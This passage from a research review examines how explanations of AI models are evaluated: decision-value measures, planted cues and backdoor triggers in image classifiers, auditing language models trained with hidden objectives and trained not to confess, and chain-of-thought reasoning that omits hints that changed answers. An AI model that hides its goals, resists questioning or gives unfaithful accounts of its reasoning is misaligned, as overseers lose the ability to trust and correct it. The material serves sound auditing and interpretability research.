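The human-complementary value is what remains after accounting for what people already know. Here it is 0.66 − 0.58 = 0.08, because an ideal agent who knew only the doctors' decisions could do no better than adopt them. The explanation itself may provide part of this value, which researchers can estimate by giving an ideal agent both the doctors' decisions and the explanation.

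The third quantity, the behavioural value, is the causal effect of the explanation on real people's scores. It is the average score of people who see the explanation minus the average score of people who see the same scans and advice without the explanation. Measuring it requires a randomised experiment.

### Uninformative or misused

Suppose the developer tries two heatmaps. One outlines the lungs the same way on every scan. The other marks a small shadow in 10 of the patients doctors would have sent home, and 9 of those 10 are ill. Someone who kept the doctors' decisions and added biopsies for the marked patients would find 37 ill patients with 50 biopsies and score (37 + 50 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.62.

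Real doctors might order those ten biopsies but also take an unmarked scan as a sign of health. Suppose they cancel 20 biopsies they would otherwise have ordered, 16 of them for ill patients. They would then find 21 ill patients with 30 biopsies and score (21 + 70 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.56.

| | Lung outline | Shadow marker |
|---|---|---|
| What the heatmap itself could add to doctors' decisions | 0 | +0.04 |
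| Effect on real doctors, if they ignore the outline | 0 | −0.02 |

The first row shows that the shadow marker is the one worth keeping, provided the developer can teach doctors that an unmarked scan may still show disease. The lung outline would look better in an experiment that measured only the effect on doctors.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Amin, Bennouna and colleagues analyse another way people misuse good information, which is counting the same evidence twice. Their theoretical model of advice subtracts a behavioural penalty for this from the value of the information. Suppose a test result raises the chance of a disease from 50% to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. An AI reads the same result and also reports 75%. A doctor who treats this as independent evidence multiplies the odds to 9 to 1 and becomes 90% sure, although the AI has added no new evidence. If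 treatment is worthwhile only above 80%, the accurate advice has led the doctor to treat when they should not. An explanation that named the test result could prevent the mistake by showing the doctor where the advice came from.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed the experiments by Bansal and colleagues and found that most of the explanations gave an ideal agent almost no information about a review beyond what people's own decisions already revealed. Their claim that their method would have predicted the disappointing results in advance is a little too strong, because by their own account an explanation can also help by drawing attention to information in the input. A heatmap, for example, might make a doctor look again at part of a scan. A low value in the first row of the table doesn't rule out this kind of help.

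They also studied explanations that could have been used better, but tested them on a language model, Qwen3-14B, instead of people. Qwen3-14B had to judge whether another model had learned from toxic comments, given a list of that model's most important internal features. The first three features contained nearly all the useful information, but they raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Five features raised it by 4, still well short of what an ideal agent could have achieved.

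If explanations fail because they repeat what people already know, choosing different content should help. Guo, Wu and colleagues adapted SHAP, a common feature attribution method, to highlight the parts of the input that would add most to people's existing decisions. In an online experiment, people who saw these highlights alongside ordinary SHAP scores improved on their unaided decisions more than those who saw only the scores or no explanation. This is a single experiment by the method's inventors, but it is one of the few in which an explanation helped more than advice alone, and the researchers had a reason to expect the result.

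### Good decisions from false explanations

None of the three values measures fidelity, because the calculations compare decisions with the patients' health, not with the model's reasons. The lung outline might accurately show that the model looks at the lungs, and the shadow marker might come from a separate program unrelated to the model's advice, but neither fact would change the values.

Faithful explanations can make decisions worse. In the property-price study, the weights distracted people from the extra bathrooms. People can also decide better with explanations that have no fidelity. When Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, they estimated that heatmaps from LIME raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points and random heatmaps by 7. The margins of error overlap, so the random heatmaps may have helped just as much. The model was far more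 accurate than the participants, so anything that persuaded them to follow it would have improved their accuracy.

The same could happen with the name classifier, which calls a film review positive if it mentions Spielberg. Suppose that 80% of the reviews mentioning him are favourable, and that people judge such reviews correctly 75% of the time on their own. A reader who sees the true explanation, with "Spielberg" highlighted, will probably think the advice is silly, decide alone and be right 75% of the time. A reader who sees the false explanation, with "enjoyable" and "masterpiece" highlighted, may accept the advice every time and be right 80% of the time. The false explanation would then lead to accuracy 5 percentage points higher, but this advantage would not hold for reviews by people who dislike Spielberg.

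If an experiment finds that doctors make better decisions when they see a model's explanation, a hospital has good reason to show it to them, at least for similar patients and the same model. But that result is no reason to believe that the explanation describes how the model reached its advice.

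## Studies in which the right answer is planted or labelled

Researchers can partly make up for the missing ground truth by setting up cases in which they know something about a model's reasons. They can generate the training data from a rule, train a flaw into the model or add a hint to its prompt. They can also ask people to read a model's written reasoning and label it faithful or unfaithful. Some of these methods establish much more about the model than others.

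### Data generated from a known rule

Suppose a researcher generates 1,000 artificial film reviews, half of them positive, and puts the word "enjoyable" in every positive review and no negative one. The researcher then knows the exact rule behind the labels. But if "masterpiece" also appears in 95% of the positive reviews and none of the negative ones, a model that relies only on "masterpiece" would label 97.5% of the reviews correctly without using the rule. An explanation that highlighted "masterpiece" would be faithful to this model, but a researcher who used the rule as the answer key would mark it wrong.

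High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the rule behind its data. To find out, the researcher has to test the model on reviews that contain only one of the two words.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 benchmark of synthetic reasoning tasks by Kim and colleagues (not the group behind HIVE). In that benchmark, feature attribution methods often marked irrelevant features as important, even in simple settings. This counts against the methods only if the model ignored those features, which researchers have to check on the model itself.

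### A false cue in the background

Researchers can also add an artificial cue to real data. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted photographs of birds onto a sky and photographs of dogs onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small image network to tell birds from dogs. To check that it had learned the cue, they showed it backgrounds with no animals, and it gave the expected label 97% of the time.

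This check shows that the background alone was enough to produce the output, but not that the network ignored the animals. Testing that would have required photographs of dogs against the sky. The researchers nevertheless used a reference map that gave all the importance to the background, and compared it with heatmaps from 15 attribution methods. The similarity ranged from 0.06 to 0.70, where 1 means identical.

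A second reference map weighted the background by the tested method's own heatmap for the same background without an animal. Similarity to this map ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. One method, VarGrad, scored 0.08 against the first map and 0.98 against the second. Because the second map comes partly from the method being tested, a high score shows mainly that the method is consistent with itself.

For the study with people, the researchers used a larger network that recognised ten breeds of dog. They recruited 54 participants through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom had experience with machine learning. Participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs with the predicted breeds and heatmaps, then rated whether the model was ready to sell on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

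The five conditions were a normal model, a model trained with a different background for each breed, a model trained on random labels, a model whose last layer had random weights, and a normal model shown breeds it had never learned. The heatmaps came from plain gradients, integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image.

With plain gradients, the average rating fell from 3.88 for the normal model to 2.35 for the one with planted backgrounds. With SmoothGrad, it fell from 3.77 to 1.98. With integrated gradients, it rose from 2.81 to 3.05 when it should have fallen. Most participants said that the heatmaps for the flawed model hadn't highlighted the part of the image they expected, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected the other faulty models more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were visibly wrong.

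Every participant saw heatmaps, so the study can't show how much the heatmaps contributed to these ratings. It also measured how willing participants were to recommend a model, not whether they could say what was wrong with it.

### When people don't know what to look for

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Later studies often found that people struggled to spot such shortcuts. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tried to explain the conflict by distinguishing people who knew which kind of cue to look for from people who didn't.

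They planted three cues in images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they calculated a spurious score:

spurious score = share of inputs that move to the planted class when the cue is added

The calculation uses only inputs that lack the cue and that the model had put in another class. For the name classifier, a researcher would insert "Spielberg" into reviews it hadn't classified as positive and count how many it then classified as positive. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

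This is better evidence than a test on backgrounds alone, because the researcher changes one thing in an ordinary image and sees whether the output changes. The normal models are also useful, because the cue is known not to matter to their output. Feature attribution methods sometimes highlighted the cue for these models too, so a person who sees a highlighted hospital tag can't conclude that the model depends on it.

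The study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible false cues. Participants judged dog breed classifiers using SmoothGrad heatmaps, a list of influential training images, or concept scores, which measure how much an output depends on a concept the user names. In a control condition, participants saw only the predictions.

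None of the explanations helped people detect the flawed models without a warning. When people were warned, only the concept scores helped, and only if the cue was visible. This makes sense because a user has to name a concept before the method can test it, so the scores could help people check a cue they already suspected.

### Hidden triggers in an image classifier

A larger study, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, asked people to identify the flaw itself. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in ResNet-50, an image network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object. Each trigger caused a particular wrong output. They planted most of the triggers by altering and relabelling one in every 3,000 training images.

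Four of the triggers were small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley face that made the network output "bullfrog". Another four changed the visual style of the whole photograph. The last four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that made it output "cicada". The smiley face worked on 95.8% of test images, but the fork worked on only 30.8%, so not every known cause reliably produced its output.

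The explanations were artificial images from feature synthesis methods, which generate or select images that push a network strongly towards a chosen output. An image made for "cicada", for example, might contain something that looks like a fork. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two of their own. They divided 1,000 participants into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from one method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For each trigger, participants chose from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

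No single method let people identify the triggers more than half the time. The group that saw everything did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. None of the methods worked for the style triggers.

The task was also easier than looking for an unknown fault in a classifier, as a developer would have to. Participants had a list containing the right answer, and the researchers had aimed the methods at the outputs that the triggers produced.

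In a separate test without participants, Casper and colleagues ran 16 feature attribution methods on images that already contained a pasted trigger. Most did little or no better than a simple edge detector at marking the trigger's position.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

In language models, researchers can plant a habit or an objective instead of a visual trigger. Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden objective and had teams of researchers investigate it in an auditing game. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) borrowed some of the game's techniques but used an AI agent as the investigator, which let them repeat the search thousands of times.

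The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. These included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, one of which explicitly penalised confessions. The combinations gave 56 models.

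The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which collected many of the model's continuations of plain text, raised this to 58.0%.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, but it gave much smaller gains on models trained on conversations. Tools that read or alter the model's internal activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession. On the corresponding conversation-trained models, success stayed at about 34%.

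Some behaviours were much easier to detect than others. Using only chat, the agent identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64.

These results don't show how well people would have done. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes underused a tool or failed to turn good evidence into the right guess, and people might make different mistakes. But the models' training would still affect how much evidence there was to find.

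### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

The main objection to these studies is that planted flaws may be simpler or more visible than natural ones. Casper and colleagues raise this themselves, because a planted trigger tends to be linked unusually strongly to the output. A natural flaw may be weaker, depend on several features at once or have no obvious name.

*AuditBench* supports this objection with experiments. Models with the same planted behaviour can be much easier or harder to audit depending on how they were trained, so a tool's success rate partly reflects the researchers' choice of training method. A tool that works on models trained on documents may be picking up traces of those documents. Results with natural behaviours are less encouraging. An activation oracle, one of the tools in *AuditBench*, was among those that failed to improve predictions in the CHIVE study by Karvonen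 and colleagues.

The usual defence of planted flaws is that finding them is a minimum test. Casper and colleagues planted a flaw that made their network output "vizsla", a breed of dog, for 98.1% of photographs redrawn in a jaguar style. No method helped people find style triggers like this one, even when the answer was one of eight options. The same methods probably would not reveal a subtler fault of that kind.

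The reply is convincing when the flaw is strong and nobody has tried to hide it. It is weaker for *AuditBench*, where the researchers trained the models to resist questioning. That training could make a planted behaviour harder to find than a natural one. Casper and colleagues are also unsure how much failure on their benchmark should count against a method.

A failure can also come from the person instead of the explanation. In the 2020 study of dog breeds, most participants noticed that the heatmaps looked wrong, but they didn't firmly reject the model. Researchers can find out which one failed by checking, without participants, whether the explanation contains the planted cue. If people miss the flaw even though the cue is there, better training or a clearer display might help, but neither will help if the cue is missing.

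### Hints added to a prompt

Researchers can introduce a known influence without retraining the model by adding a hint to a question, such as "I think the answer is B". They ask the question with and without the hint. If the answer changes and the model's written reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning may have left out a cause of the answer.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted six kinds of hint in 498 multiple-choice questions and tested 12 open-weight language models. When a hint changed the answer, the share of reasoning that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Chen and colleagues (2025) had found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

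The experiment shows that the hint influenced the answer, but researchers still need a way to judge whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young reports that three automated classifiers, applied to the same 10,276 changed answers, gave acknowledgement rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to a user's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

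An answer can also change by chance, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, collected problems that a model got wrong without a hint and right with one. When they reran these problems without the hint, the model solved 59% of them. Young turned random sampling off, which should reduce such chance changes.

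Running each version many times, as CHIVE does, is safer. Suppose a model answers B in 6 of 30 runs without a hint and in 24 of 30 with it. The hint clearly matters, but about a quarter of the B answers given with the hint would probably have been B anyway. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the hint's overall effect than of the reason for any single answer.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, used a weaker test on 11 models in December 2025. Every hint pointed to a wrong option, and Mehta treated choosing that option as evidence that the hint had influenced the model. But a model that gets 15% of four-option questions wrong without a hint, with its errors spread evenly, would choose the hinted option 5% of the time even if the hint had no effect.

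Mehta found that models mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of trials. The trials counted include those in which models ignored the hint and answered correctly, where leaving it out of the reasoning isn't necessarily unfaithful. When the prompt told models to look for hints and report them, they did so every time, but they also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of trials that had none.

Some of these false reports may come from the counting method. Mehta's program counted a response as acknowledging a hint if it contained any term from a list that included "hint" and "notice", so "I notice no hints" would count as an acknowledgement.

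### Annotators as the answer key

Most written reasoning involves no planted hint, so some researchers ask people to judge its faithfulness directly. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 1,000 chains of thought from the language models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions covered logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions.

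Two experts in language model reasoning read each question, chain of thought and final answer, and labelled the reasoning faithful, unfaithful or uncertain. Their instructions were not to judge whether the answer was right, and to accept reasoning with errors as faithful if it truthfully showed how the model had reasoned.

The two annotators first worked alone. They then discussed the cases on which they disagreed or felt unsure, checked each other's labels against more detailed criteria and discarded any case they couldn't settle. The final kappa was between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the subject. This is very high, but discussing disagreements and dropping the hardest cases raises agreement, so it doesn't show how often the annotators would have agreed independently.

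Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning, so they had the annotators look for signs of unfaithfulness in the text. The most common sign was a skipped step, and the second most common was an argument that focused on the chosen answer and neglected the alternatives.

One question asked for an ethnic group whose members love dancing. The model chose "The Irish are an ethnic group where people love dancing" over the correct answer, that there is no group in which everyone loves dancing. The response was labelled unfaithful, with the explanation "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning". The model may well have chosen its answer first and justified it afterwards, but a model that actually reached the stereotype through its stated reasoning could have written the same text.

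### Right answers and wrong answers

Angdembay and colleagues reanalysed the published labels in 2026 after separating right answers from wrong ones. They first had to correct the dataset's documentation, which had swapped the codes for the two groups. They also tested whether automated methods could reproduce the labels. The methods' scores in the table can be read like those in the CHIVE study, where guessing would score 0.5.

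| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled faithful | 682 | 281 |
| Labelled unfaithful | 107 | 233 |
| Share labelled unfaithful | 14% | 45% |
| Score of a language model judge (GPT-4o mini) | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Scores of the more successful automated measures | 0.63 to 0.67 | Not detectably above chance |

Of the 340 chains labelled unfaithful, 233 (69%) led to wrong answers. In Shen and colleagues' own counts, from a somewhat smaller set, the figure was 204 of 389 (52%). In both sets, annotators were at least twice as likely to call reasoning unfaithful when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

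A program that used an answer key to label every wrong answer unfaithful, without reading any of the reasoning, would score about 0.70 on the whole dataset. The language model judge scored 0.78. Much of the judge's score could come from recognising wrong answers, so a researcher who saw only the overall score might overestimate how well it detects unfaithfulness.

The pattern may arise because models invent more of their reasoning when they don't know the answer. It may also arise because annotators look harder for faults when they can see that an answer is wrong, as participants did in Park and colleagues' experiment on moral verdicts. The dataset can't separate these explanations because nobody knows how the models reached their answers.

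The annotators' disagreement with one automated measure is just as hard to settle. The measure deletes reasoning steps one at a time and records how much the probability of the answer changes, on the assumption that faithful reasoning should matter to the answer. It scored 0.35, so it tended to rate the chains that people called unfaithful as more faithful than the others. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem works out the deleted step again. But if the model didn't need the written step, the annotators may have been too generous in calling the reasoning faithful.

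### Do the labels measure more than plausibility?

The annotators saw only what any rater sees, so the objection to ratings applies to their labels too. Their expertise and agreement make the labels more consistent but give the annotators no access to the model's reasons, so the labels are mostly careful judgements of plausibility.

Some labels have a stronger basis than others. If a chain of thought argues for one option but gives another as the answer, it can't be a complete account of how the model reached that answer, and a reader can see this without knowing anything about the model. A skipped step is weaker evidence, because the model may have worked out that step without writing it down.

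Angdembay and colleagues found some outside support for the labels. They trained simple classifiers on a model's activations to recognise chains of thought whose answers had changed after a hint. On Llama's wrong answers, these classifiers also distinguished the chains that annotators called unfaithful from the rest, with an average score of 0.62. A classifier given only the questions did not distinguish them, so question difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the result. But the effect was modest, and the same test failed on Qwen when the hints came from mathematics problems.

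They also tried a simpler way to produce unfaithful reasoning, giving a model the correct answer and telling it to write a justification. Classifiers could recognise these justifications in all seven models tested, but the training didn't transfer to the reasoning that people had labelled. Planted unfaithfulness can be easy to detect and still differ from the kind that annotators label.

Researchers could test annotators more directly by mixing reasoning influenced by a hint with reasoning from ordinary runs, removing the hints and asking which is which. One of Angdembay and colleagues' examples suggests that annotators would find it difficult to tell them apart. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered E to a mathematics problem. After a hint that the answer was B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint.

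## Comparisons of human results with automated fidelity scores

Because people are expensive to recruit and can't see why a model gave its output, many researchers instead use fidelity scores, which a program computes without human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted experiments to show that such scores reflect something people need before researchers relied on them. Several studies have since compared fidelity scores, or scores that papers treat as equivalent, with how people responded to the same explanations. Most found a weak relationship or none. These results are hard to interpret because fidelity scores can be wrong, as people's judgements can.

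### A deletion test on one sentence

Many fidelity scores come from deletion tests. A program removes the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest, one after another, and records the model's output each time. If the model relied on those parts, its output should change quickly.

Take the review "Spielberg returns with an enjoyable film, close to a masterpiece" and an explanation that ranks "masterpiece" first and "enjoyable" second. The praise classifier gives these words weights of 1.4 and 1.2, while the name classifier responds only to "Spielberg". The table shows the probability of "positive" as the program deletes words:

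| Words deleted | Praise classifier | Name classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 93% |
| "masterpiece" | 77% | 93% |
| "masterpiece" and "enjoyable" | 50% | 93% |
| Average | 73% | 93% |

The average is a simple deletion score, and a lower score counts as more faithful. Here the score is correct, because the explanation is true of the praise classifier and false of the name classifier. The test can distinguish the two classifiers because it runs the model, whereas a person rating the highlight cannot.

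There are many automated fidelity scores. Zafar and colleagues used infidelity, the percentage of the text that a program has to delete, in order of importance, before the model changes its label. An insertion test instead starts with an empty text and adds the highest-ranked words first, so a faithful explanation should make the label's probability rise quickly.

### Why the scores are not ground truth

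When a model only adds up word weights, deleting a word shows exactly what it contributed. Most models are more complicated. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) gives the example of a model that needs only one of two inputs. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 93% if a review contains "enjoyable", "masterpiece" or both, and 50% otherwise. If a review contains both words, deleting either one leaves the probability at 93%, so whichever word the program deletes first will look useless.

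With this classifier, deletion and insertion scores can favour different explanations. Suppose one explanation ranks "masterpiece" first and "enjoyable" last of the ten words in the review, and another ranks "film" first, "masterpiece" second and "enjoyable" third.

- In the deletion test, the explanation that starts with "film" brings the probability down to 50% after three words. The one that starts with "masterpiece" needs all ten, so it gets the worse score.
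- In the insertion test, the explanation that starts with "masterpiece" brings the probability up to 93% with one word. The one that starts with "film" needs two, so now it gets the worse score.

Deletion also creates inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. After two deletions, the Spielberg review reads "Spielberg returns with an film, close to a". A neural network that learned from real reviews may respond to the broken grammar as well as to the missing praise. Replacing the important pixels in a photograph with grey patches causes the same problem. Some researchers therefore retrain the model after each round of deletion so that it gets used to damaged inputs, as Colin, Fel and colleagues explain in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021).

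But a retrained model may rely on different features from the original. If a researcher deleted "Spielberg" from every review and retrained the name classifier, it might learn to rely on praise and be just as accurate as before. The researcher would conclude that the name had not mattered, even though the original classifier used only the name.

The program must also replace what it deletes, and Colin and colleagues note that an explanation method scores better if it uses the same replacement in its own calculations. For example, Zafar and colleagues' version of SHAP calculates a word's importance by replacing words with a placeholder for unknown vocabulary. A deletion test with the same placeholder would give SHAP an advantage.

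*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the scores varied with the predicted class and different scores disagreed about the same explanation. Zafar and colleagues found a related disagreement between two automated checks on highlights from integrated gradients. The first check compared highlights from two copies of a model trained from different random starting points, which should match. The second compared highlights from a trained model and a partly randomised one, which should differ. Highlighted sentences usually did better than highlighted words on the first check but worse on the second.

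Some scores that papers use to judge explanations don't test the model's behaviour. The pointing game, which works like Wang and Wang's test on handwritten digits, checks whether a heatmap's brightest point falls inside a box around the object. *AttributionLab* (2023) notes that the network may be using other features. For text, researchers often compare a method's word scores with labels that people gave the same words. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) criticises this practice. These scores measure agreement with people, so they are closer to plausibility than to fidelity.

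### Recognising emotions in masked faces

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, gave people and a neural network the same task. Sixty-two Mechanical Turk workers looked at photographs of angry or happy faces, which showed only the pixels that an explanation method had ranked as most important to the network. Each face appeared ten times in a row, starting with 5% of its pixels and ending with 60%, and each time people chose "anger", "happiness" or "I don't know".

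The study compared plain gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. People were most accurate with guided backpropagation and least accurate with plain gradients, especially when about 15% of the pixels were visible. For the automated score, Biessmann and Refiano fed the masked photographs to the network and measured how well it recognised the emotion. This produced no clear ranking of the methods, and plain gradients sometimes scored highest.

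Biessmann and Refiano also recorded response times, which they describe in an earlier version of the study, *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019). People slowed slightly when about 15% of the pixels were visible, then sped up once they had recognised the expression and could keep clicking the same button. The comparison with the automated score used only accuracy.

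The network was a poor choice for this comparison. According to the 2019 version, it was right about 59% of the time on 114 photographs, 69 of which showed happiness. Always answering "happiness" would have been right 61% of the time. The network also performed best with about 30% of the pixels visible, better than on the original test. Its behaviour on masked faces is therefore weak evidence of how it handles whole ones, and it would be hard to rank even very different explanations using a score based on that behaviour.

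The human ranking doesn't measure fidelity either. People had to recognise an expression from the remaining pixels, and the outline of a mouth helps a lot with that. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that guided backpropagation tends to preserve outlines even when a network's weights are random. It could therefore rank first without revealing anything about the network.

People who saw guided backpropagation also tended to repeat the network's wrong answers more often. The visible pixels may have misled them, but these people also had more chances to match the network's mistakes, because when few pixels were visible they gave an answer instead of "I don't know" almost twice as often as people who saw plain gradients.

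### Words, sentences and supporting facts

Zafar and colleagues compared infidelity with information transfer rate. They measured infidelity as the share of a text that a program had to delete before BERT changed its label. For film reviews, this was 15% when the program removed the highest-ranked words and 61% when it removed whole sentences. For Wikipedia articles, the figures were 38% and 57%. Words therefore had the better fidelity score on both tasks, but people's transfer rate was higher with sentences.

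The researchers call this a possible misalignment, but words are almost bound to score better than sentences. Suppose a review has ten sentences of ten words each, and the model changes its label only after six particular words, each in a different sentence, are deleted. Deleting those words removes 6% of the text, while deleting their sentences removes 60%. Infidelity would be ten times as high for sentences even if both rankings were perfectly faithful. The study is also weak evidence about fidelity scores in general, because it compares only two formats and found no significant difference in people's accuracy between them.

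*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) compared 15 systems. Ten were real systems from the public leaderboard of HotpotQA, a test in which a system answers a question using excerpts from ten Wikipedia articles. The system also marks the sentences that support its answer, and these serve as the explanation. The other five were artificial systems added to cover extreme cases, such as one that paired correct answers with random sentences. Each of 75 participants judged 25 answers from one system, rating among other things whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct.

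The automated scores mostly measured how far a system's answers and chosen sentences overlapped with those of human annotators. Schuff and colleagues compared these scores with people's ratings using Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of pairs of systems that the score and the ratings rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Most of the values were below 0.5, meaning that more than a quarter of the pairs were ranked in opposite orders. Scores for the answers were closely associated with people's ratings of correctness, but no score for the explanations was associated with a particular rating.

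The link between the leaderboard's main score and the ratings also weakened over time, and some correlations became negative. Schuff and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This is plausible, but they calculated each correlation over a 12-month window, so each one covers only a few of the ten real systems.

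Neither the scores nor the ratings in this study measure fidelity. The scores compare the sentences a system chose with those people chose, and Schuff and colleagues say they assume explanations are faithful. Still, a score built from human judgements is strikingly poor at predicting other human judgements. Random answering probably isn't the main reason. Schuff and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Clinciu and colleagues in which the best of 11 automated scores correlated with ratings of written explanations at only 0.39, while two of the human ratings correlated with each other at 0.82.

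### Objects, dogs and heatmaps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 laypeople whether ResNet-34, an image network, had labelled photographs correctly. The photographs came from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 categories, or from a set covering 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the network's label and confidence. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the network as confident as possible.

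The researchers scored the heatmaps with the pointing game and two measures of overlap with hand-drawn boxes. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations between these scores and people's accuracy were 0.15 to 0.22. In all other cases, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. People were often right even when the heatmap missed the object.

These correlations are across photographs, not explanation methods, and there was little data for each photograph. Only two people saw some combinations of photograph and heatmap, so accuracy for those could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Noise like this pushes a correlation towards zero. The researchers also used only photographs that the network had labelled correctly, so people could do well by accepting every label.

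In a more informative comparison, they showed one group heatmaps from a separate program that marks the most prominent object in any photograph without using ResNet-34. On ImageNet, including photographs altered to fool the network, this group was right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for people with Grad-CAM and 72.4% for people with no heatmap. A heatmap unrelated to the classifier was about as useful as one calculated from it, so higher fidelity could hardly have improved people's accuracy on this task.

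### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues asked people to predict the model's answers rather than judge them. They recruited 1,150 people through Mechanical Turk for three tasks. In one, a network distinguished wolves from huskies by the background. In another, a network distinguished two families of leaves that laypeople can't easily tell apart. In the third, a network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the examples people saw were its mistakes.

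Each participant had three rounds. In each round they studied five photographs with the network's labels and, in most groups, heatmaps from one method. They then predicted the labels of seven new photographs without heatmaps, though they could look back at the examples. The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of a group that had trained without heatmaps, so a result above 1 means that the heatmaps helped:

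| Method | Wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Heatmap made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly helped people on the wolf task. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped on the leaf task, and no method helped on the fox task. Colin and colleagues compared these results with a deletion score and found no positive relationship, and possibly a weak negative one. The methods that helped people least on the wolf and leaf tasks had some of the best deletion scores.

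This is better evidence than the other studies provide, because the score depends on the network and the human task clearly distinguished some methods from others. But with only six methods per task, a correlation has to be stronger than 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the study can't rule out a moderate positive relationship.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed for foxes because they show which areas of an image influenced a network, but not which features of those areas mattered. When a heatmap highlights the background, most people will notice the snow. A heatmap that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether their shape, size or colour mattered. In line with this, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked alike. However, the study had only three tasks, and other differences between the tasks could explain the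 pattern.

According to Baer and colleagues, Kares and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with three heatmap methods on ImageNet. Questionnaires, tests of people's understanding and automated scores did not all rank the same method best.

### Changing fidelity directly

The methods in these studies differ in much more than fidelity. A Grad-CAM heatmap is a smooth blob, while plain gradients produce scattered dots, and either could be easier to use for reasons unrelated to the model. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by making all the heatmaps themselves and varying only how well they matched the true answer. Earlier experiments had compared correct explanations with deliberately wrong ones, but had not tested different degrees of correctness.

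The researchers generated jagged curves of 200 points and added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) to a randomly placed stretch of 30 points. They told participants that an AI had classified the curves, but there was no real model, and the "decision" was the class the researchers had built in. The random part of each curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to find without help.

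A heatmap marked the stretch that supposedly drove the decision. For one group, it covered the whole stretch. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch and also marked irrelevant points. The heatmap's position was unrelated to the class, so it couldn't reveal the answer. Even a perfect heatmap showed people only where to look, and they still had to work out that peaks meant A and valleys meant B.

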